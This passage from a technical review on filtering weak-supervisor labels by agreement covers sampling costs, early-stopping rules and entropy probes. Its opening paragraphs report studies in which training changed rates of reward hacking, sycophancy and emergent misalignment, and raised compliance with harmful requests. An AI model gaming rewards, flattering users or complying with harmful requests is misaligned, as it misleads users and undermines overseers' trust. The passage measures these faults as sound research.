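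However, much of the effect did not depend on selecting consistent replies. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several replies makes a fault more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. In their data, the score usually had little relation to the fault. Reward hacking also fell by about as much or more when the methods generated only one reply.

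They then trained models on a single greedily decoded reply per prompt, with no scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average drop in emergent misalignment was only 0.8 points. Training on generated labels therefore seems to account for much of the reduction, possibly because those labels differ from the model's usual replies in style and content.

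Sycophancy showed a different pattern, falling by 0.7 points on average in the runs without selection but rising by 4.2 points with Self-Confidence and 7.8 with Self-Refinement. The difference between Multi-View Consistency and training without selection was also statistically significant. Choosing or refining replies thus appears to contribute to the rise in sycophancy, which is the study's most relevant finding for agreement filters.

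The effect also depended on the starting model: consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had used ACT and BCT to reduce sycophancy. Training a model to match its usual behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good, and Africa and Mani explain the conflicting results by noting that the earlier models usually gave honest replies to the plain prompts, while their own models were already sycophantic.

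The faults were artificial, language models judged many of the replies, and each 70B experiment ran only once. Still, scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose as a side effect in 489 of the 494 runs with a before-and-after comparison. The average rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Training can therefore reduce one fault while making a model less safe in another respect.

### Removing the confidently wrong examples

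If training on stable errors is harmful, removing them should help. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) tried this in a system that builds a memory of useful reasoning steps and leaves the language model unchanged. The system asks the model each question ten times. When the answers agree closely enough, it treats the majority answer as correct, stores steps from the reasoning and trains small classifiers to predict when each step will be useful. It then uses the stored steps and classifiers to help with questions on which the answers disagree.

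With GPT-4.1 mini on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, the repeated answers agreed on 17 questions, and the majority was right on 13 of them. The system scored 60.3% when it trained the classifiers on all 17 and 60.0% when it trained them on only the 13 correct ones. This difference is well within the margin of error, so including the four wrong examples did no measurable harm.

Tong and Gong suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. Human raters scored the correctness of individual steps from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.40 when the confident answer was wrong and 1.85 when it was right. Removing the wrong examples also left the system with less to train on.

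This is weak evidence about training a student on weak labels, because it involves only four examples and the classifiers learned when to use a piece of advice rather than what the answer was. The system also kept the majority answer on questions with high agreement, so the four wrong answers stayed wrong in both versions. The test could only show whether they affected the other 13 questions.

The chess experiment in *Trust Functions* is closer to the weak-to-strong problem, and replacing the selected weak labels with true ones did not improve the student there either. But the researchers selected those labels with a probe trained on known answers, which can remove some stable errors that an agreement filter would keep. A more direct test would filter one supervisor's labels by agreement, correct only the stable errors that remain, and compare students trained on the corrected and uncorrected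 labels.

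## What agreement costs in computation

To measure agreement, the supervisor has to answer every question several times instead of once, which multiplies the computation needed for labelling. The extra computation is trivial for a small model that writes one-word answers. For a model that reasons at length, it can cost as much as a better supervisor or a useful number of expert checks.

### Questions, samples and tokens

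Providers usually charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a dataset has $Q$ questions, each prompt has $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens, and the supervisor gives $N$ replies of $t_{\text{out}}$ tokens each. If $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{cache}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token that is read for the first time, read again or written, the cost is

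$$Q\,\big[\,p_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}} + (N-1)\,p_{\text{cache}}\,t_{\text{in}} + N\,p_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}}\,\big] + \text{grouping} + \text{paraphrasing}$$

Processing a prompt again takes little computation because the model can store the intermediate results it computed for each token. Those results depend on all the earlier tokens, so another prompt can reuse them only up to the first token that differs. Ten samples of one prompt can therefore share all of the input processing, while ten paraphrases of a question can share only the processing of the instructions and worked examples that come before it. If the worked examples are also reordered, most of that shared processing is lost.

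Grouping answers takes almost no computation when they are option letters or numbers. For free text, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) point out in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. If a program compares each answer with one member of every existing group, ten answers need 9 comparisons when they all match and 45 when they all differ. Checking entailment in both directions doubles this to between 18 and 90 classifier calls.

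An example with 10,000 questions, each with a 500-token prompt, shows which terms matter. Because prices change often, it uses round, illustrative figures for a small model: $0.10 per million tokens read, $0.01 per million reread and $0.40 per million written.

| Length of each reply | One answer | Ten answers to one prompt | One answer to each of ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | $0.54 | $1.35 | $5.40 |
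| 600 tokens | $2.90 | $24.95 | $29.00 |
| 10,000 tokens | $40.50 | $400.95 | $405.00 |

Asking variants of a question costs four times as much as sampling the same question repeatedly when the replies are short, but only 1% more when the replies are very long. Writing nine 100-token paraphrases of each question would add about $3.60, not including any checks that the paraphrases preserve the meaning.

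All three lengths are realistic. Qwen2.5-7B's replies in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* averaged about 600 tokens. In *Concise-9B* (2026), a reasoning model used about 11,000 tokens per problem on one group of tests and 25,000 on another, including some second and third attempts. For a supervisor like that, the number of reasoning chains determines almost all of the computation.

### What extra samples buy

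If the supervisor gives its leading answer with probability $q$, the standard error of the vote share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

For a $q$ of 0.8, the standard error of the vote share is 0.13 with 10 samples and 0.06 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The extra precision helps a filter exclude questions whose true share is below its threshold. Suppose we keep labels with a vote share of at least 0.8. A question on which the supervisor's leading answer has a true share of only 0.6 passes 17% of the time with 10 samples and 0.6% of the time with 40. But a question on which the supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time passes in both cases.

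Better models gain little accuracy from more samples. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that token use grew almost in proportion to the number of samples. Yet 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% on MATH-500 with three samples and to 99.6% with 15. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, but this may be because another model, rather than a plain vote, chose the final answer.

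Loo measured the accuracy of the answers, whereas a filter needs a score that ranks them. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured ranking for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared the vote share with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each model stated alongside its answer. The table gives average AUROCs:

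| Score | Answers per question | Mathematics | Science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

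Two answers with stated confidence ranked labels better than eight answers with either score alone, at about a quarter of the cost. Two answers reveal little by themselves because they either match or don't. If right answers match with probability $g_r$ and wrong ones with probability $g_w$, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{g_r - g_w}{2}$$

The 0.706 for mathematics therefore means the two answers matched about 41 percentage points more often when the label was right than when it was wrong. Stated confidence helps by distinguishing among the many questions on which both answers match.

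More samples did not always help much. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, the AUROC of the vote share rose only from 0.570 with two answers to 0.597 with eight, as we would expect if the model repeated most of its few errors across samples. It is unclear whether stated confidence would help as much with other supervisors, since combining signals did not improve the ranking in Ding's small test of GPT-4.1 mini.

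For free-text answers, a better estimator can reduce the number of samples needed. Ciosek and colleagues treat the supervisor's probability for each meaning as unknown and compute the expected semantic entropy given the answers so far. They also use the probability the supervisor assigned to each answer. If the supervisor gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, one sample is enough to establish that the entropy is low. Their method requires a few hundred example questions to estimate how many meanings the answers usually have, but those questions don't need to be labeled with correct answers.

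Ciosek and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and dataset. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.749 for the new estimator. With five samples, the averages were 0.765 and 0.781. When they also drew more samples for questions with uncertain entropy, the new estimator matched the original method's AUROC with 59% as many samples.

### Stopping early

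A fixed number of samples wastes money on questions where the leading answer is soon clear. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which decides after each answer whether to ask for another:

1. Draw an answer and update the counts. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up.
2. Ignore all other answers and treat the leader's true share against the runner-up as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Given the votes, this share has a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$.
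3. Compute the probability that the share is above one half.
4. Stop if that probability exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches a limit, such as 40. Otherwise, draw another answer.

With no votes for a rival, the probability is $1 - 0.5^{\,v_1+1}$, which is 0.938 after three votes and 0.969 after four, so the program stops after four matching answers. The leader needs six votes if a rival has one, and eight if a rival has two. The 95% threshold is not a guarantee, because the program checks after every answer. If a supervisor is split evenly between two answers, its first four answers will match an eighth of the time, and the program will stop.

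Across 17 reasoning and coding datasets, Adaptive-Consistency barely changed accuracy. It reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 10.0 for GPT-3.5 but only to 21.7 for Vicuna-13B, a weaker model.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, used a simpler rule. Their program draws answers in windows of five or eight and stops as soon as all the answers in one window match. If that never happens, it votes over all the samples at the limit. A computer can generate a whole window at once, so this is faster than deciding after every answer. The table gives the average number of samples:

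| Model | GSM8K, limit of 40 | MATH, limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.2 | 62.5 |

Early stopping saves the fewest samples when a weak model answers hard questions, because its answers seldom agree. Llama-2 7B used nearly all its samples on MATH and still got only 7.7% of the problems right. The models tested are old, but this pattern matters for weak supervision.

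Ding simulated early stopping on the stored GPT-4.1 answers. A rule that stopped at consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and it used 82% fewer for GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting. The majority answers were wrong 60.3% of the time with or without early stopping, so agreement was a good guide to when more samples would not change the error rate, even though most answers were wrong.

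### A stopping rule for filters

These methods are designed to find the leading answer, so they draw the most answers on questions where the votes are divided. A filter would discard most of those labels. If it requires eight matching votes out of ten, it can stop once an answer has eight votes, or once at least three votes have gone to answers other than the leader, because no answer can then reach eight. Stopping early in this way keeps exactly the same labels as drawing all ten answers.

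In the example of 1,000 questions, this takes an average of 8.7 samples per easy or misleading question and 5.8 per hard one. The overall average is 8.0, which reduces sampling by about 20%. The reduction would be larger for a supervisor that answers inconsistently on more questions.

However, early stopping makes vote shares harder to compare. If sampling stops after four matching answers, the vote share is 1.0, but a supervisor with a true share of 0.8 will give four matching answers 41% of the time. Someone who wants to rank or weight labels, rather than keep or discard them, should use the same number of samples for every question or a score that accounts for differences in sample size.

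### Newer stopping methods

A single reply can provide more information than one vote. When the supervisor chooses among fixed options, its software can report the probability of each option at the end of the reasoning. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B assigned probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 to four options. A vote would record only the option the model happened to write.

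Huang and colleagues use these probabilities in a betting rule like the one described earlier for certifying a leading answer. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the true shares of the top two answers, a method that uses only votes needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ when the gap is small. With the full probabilities, the number can be proportional to $1/\Delta$ instead, if every reasoning chain leads to similar probabilities. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, their method needed an average of 188 samples for 95% confidence, while a method that used votes needed 908. With a gap of 0.4, the averages were 21 and 72.

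On 90 multiple-choice questions, the method used 46% to 96% fewer samples than vote-based methods, but Huang and colleagues had flattened the model's probabilities to bring the answers closer together. With unaltered probabilities, the advantage varied between models. Using at most 128 samples, the method correctly certified the leading answer 90.8% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B, against 89.3% for the better vote-based method. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 56.6% and 37.5%. Using the probabilities helps little if the reasoning has already settled on one option, as it usually had for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA. Huang and colleagues also say that their method shares voting's weakness when the model is confidently wrong.

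Another approach adds the model's confidence to the stopping rule. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that counting every answer equally leads to unnecessary sampling. As *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes its method, the program accepts the first answer if its confidence score $s$ is high enough. Otherwise, it keeps sampling and gives each answer a weight of

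$$\max\!\left(1,\; e^{\lambda (s-\mu)/\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on calibration data, and $\lambda$ controls how much confidence matters. If $\lambda$ is 1, an answer two standard deviations above the mean counts as 7.4 votes, which is enough to satisfy a 95% stopping rule by itself. This is risky for filtering weak labels. A confident stable error would be accepted after one sample, and there would be no second answer to compare it with.

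*Concise-9B* tests a way to check a reasoning chain against itself. At checkpoints along the chain, the program prompts the model for its current answer, which takes about 48 tokens because the model reuses the stored reasoning. If the chain finished normally and the answers at the last two checkpoints match the final one, the program accepts it. If not, it draws a second chain, and a third if the first two disagree. Compared with always drawing at least two chains, this used 0.67 times as many tokens and solved 1,979 problems instead of 1,984. But matching answers within one chain show only that the answer had stopped changing before the end, so they are weaker evidence than matching answers from separate chains.

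*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between answers the model reasons out in words and answers computed by programs it writes, and can stop once the two methods agree. Comparing the methods could reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses, such as arithmetic slips that the model makes consistently in words. If the model has misunderstood the question, both methods could still give the same wrong answer.

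### Predicting agreement from one answer

A probe can estimate how much a supervisor's answers would vary without drawing them all. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains one in four steps:

1. Draw several answers to each training question and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Mark each question as having high or low entropy.
3. Run the model once on each question and save its internal activations at a single token, either just before the model starts its answer or near the end of it.
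4. Train a linear classifier to predict the high or low mark from those activations.

After training, the probe needs one pass through the model per question, and it can make a prediction before the model writes anything. If we train it on 1,000 questions with ten samples each and then label another 9,000 questions once, we need 19,000 samples instead of the 100,000 needed to sample every question ten times. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts the method to programming by grouping programs that behave the same way.

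Entropy probes can be trained on questions without known answers, which is their main advantage over probes trained to predict correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* found that correctness probes did better on the kind of question used in training, but entropy probes did better on new tasks. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on this work, estimates that entropy probes lose about 10% of precision relative to full semantic entropy.

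A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will presumably also miss stable errors, because it learns to predict low entropy for questions where the supervisor repeats the same wrong answer. A probe trained on known answers, like the one in *Trust Functions*, could catch some of these errors. It needs little extra computation because it reuses the activations the supervisor produced while writing its label.

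*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) trains the model itself to output a confidence that matches the agreement among many sampled answers, so a single answer comes with an estimate of how much repeated samples would agree with it. The repeated sampling is again needed only once, for training, and an error the model makes consistently would again get a high score.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

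The obvious alternative to asking each question ten times is to ask ten times as many questions. Suppose we can afford 10,000 answers and have plenty of unlabelled questions in the same proportions as the 1,000-question example:

| Plan | Questions asked | Labels kept | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, keep everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,550 | 65.5% |
| Two answers, keep if they match | 5,000 | 3,425 | 2,638 | 77.0% |
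| Three answers, keep if all match | 3,333 | 1,898 | 1,512 | 79.6% |
| Ten answers, keep if eight match | 1,000 | 700 | 561 | 80.1% |

For the same amount of computation, two answers per question give nearly five times as many labels as ten, and the labels are only three percentage points less accurate. Two or three answers therefore seem to be the best choice for this supervisor, unless questions are scarce. Whether two are better than one depends on how much wrong labels harm the student's training.

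*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that when human labellers were noisy, collecting several labels per example could be worth more than labelling new examples, especially if new examples were expensive to obtain. Relabelling uncertain examples generally worked better than relabelling everything equally. But the paper's basic model assumed that labellers make independent errors, so extra labels kept improving the majority as long as each labeller was right more than half the time. Repeated answers from one language model share its systematic errors, so extra answers stop improving the majority much sooner.

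The money could also pay for a better supervisor. In Ding's routing simulation, always using GPT-4.1 nano gave 30% accuracy, even with a majority vote over 50 samples, while always using GPT-4.1 mini gave 40%. A better supervisor can reduce stable errors, which more samples from the old one will not do. This option is unavailable when the supervisor is already the best one that people can trust.

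Expert checks are expensive per label, but they measure the share of stable answers that are wrong, which repeated sampling cannot do. Suppose an expert takes five minutes per label and earns $60 an hour, so each check costs $5 and 100 checks cost $500. Drawing ten replies to each of 10,000 questions costs about $25 if each reply is 600 tokens long, and about $400 if each is 10,000 tokens long. The number of checks needed for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so for a million questions the 100 checks would still cost $500, while the long replies would cost about $40,000.

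The checked labels should be a random sample of those that passed the filter, since the student will learn from those. If none of 100 checked labels is wrong, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. A sensible plan for many datasets is therefore to draw two or three answers per question and spend the rest of the budget on checks.

### When the supervisor is a person

A person has to reread a question to answer it again, so a second answer takes nearly as long as the first. If 1,000 questions take five minutes each, one round of answers takes about 83 hours, and a second brings the total to nearly 167.

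Memory also makes the second answer less informative. Suppose a person remembers and repeats their earlier answer with probability $m$, and otherwise thinks afresh and reaches the same answer with probability $g$. The two answers will match with probability

$$m + (1-m)\,g$$

If $g$ is 0.7 and $m$ is 0.5, the answers will match 85% of the time, and the person will seem more reliable than they are. We can't work out $g$ from the matches without knowing $m$. Waiting longer, rewording the question or shuffling the options should reduce $m$, but each adds delay or work.

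Vul and Pashler's experiment suggests that, for the same wages, asking a second person is usually better value than asking the same person again. Asking the same person again is still useful for estimating how consistent they are overall, but a sample of the questions is enough for that. Repeating a random 100 of the 1,000 questions a few weeks later would add about eight hours.
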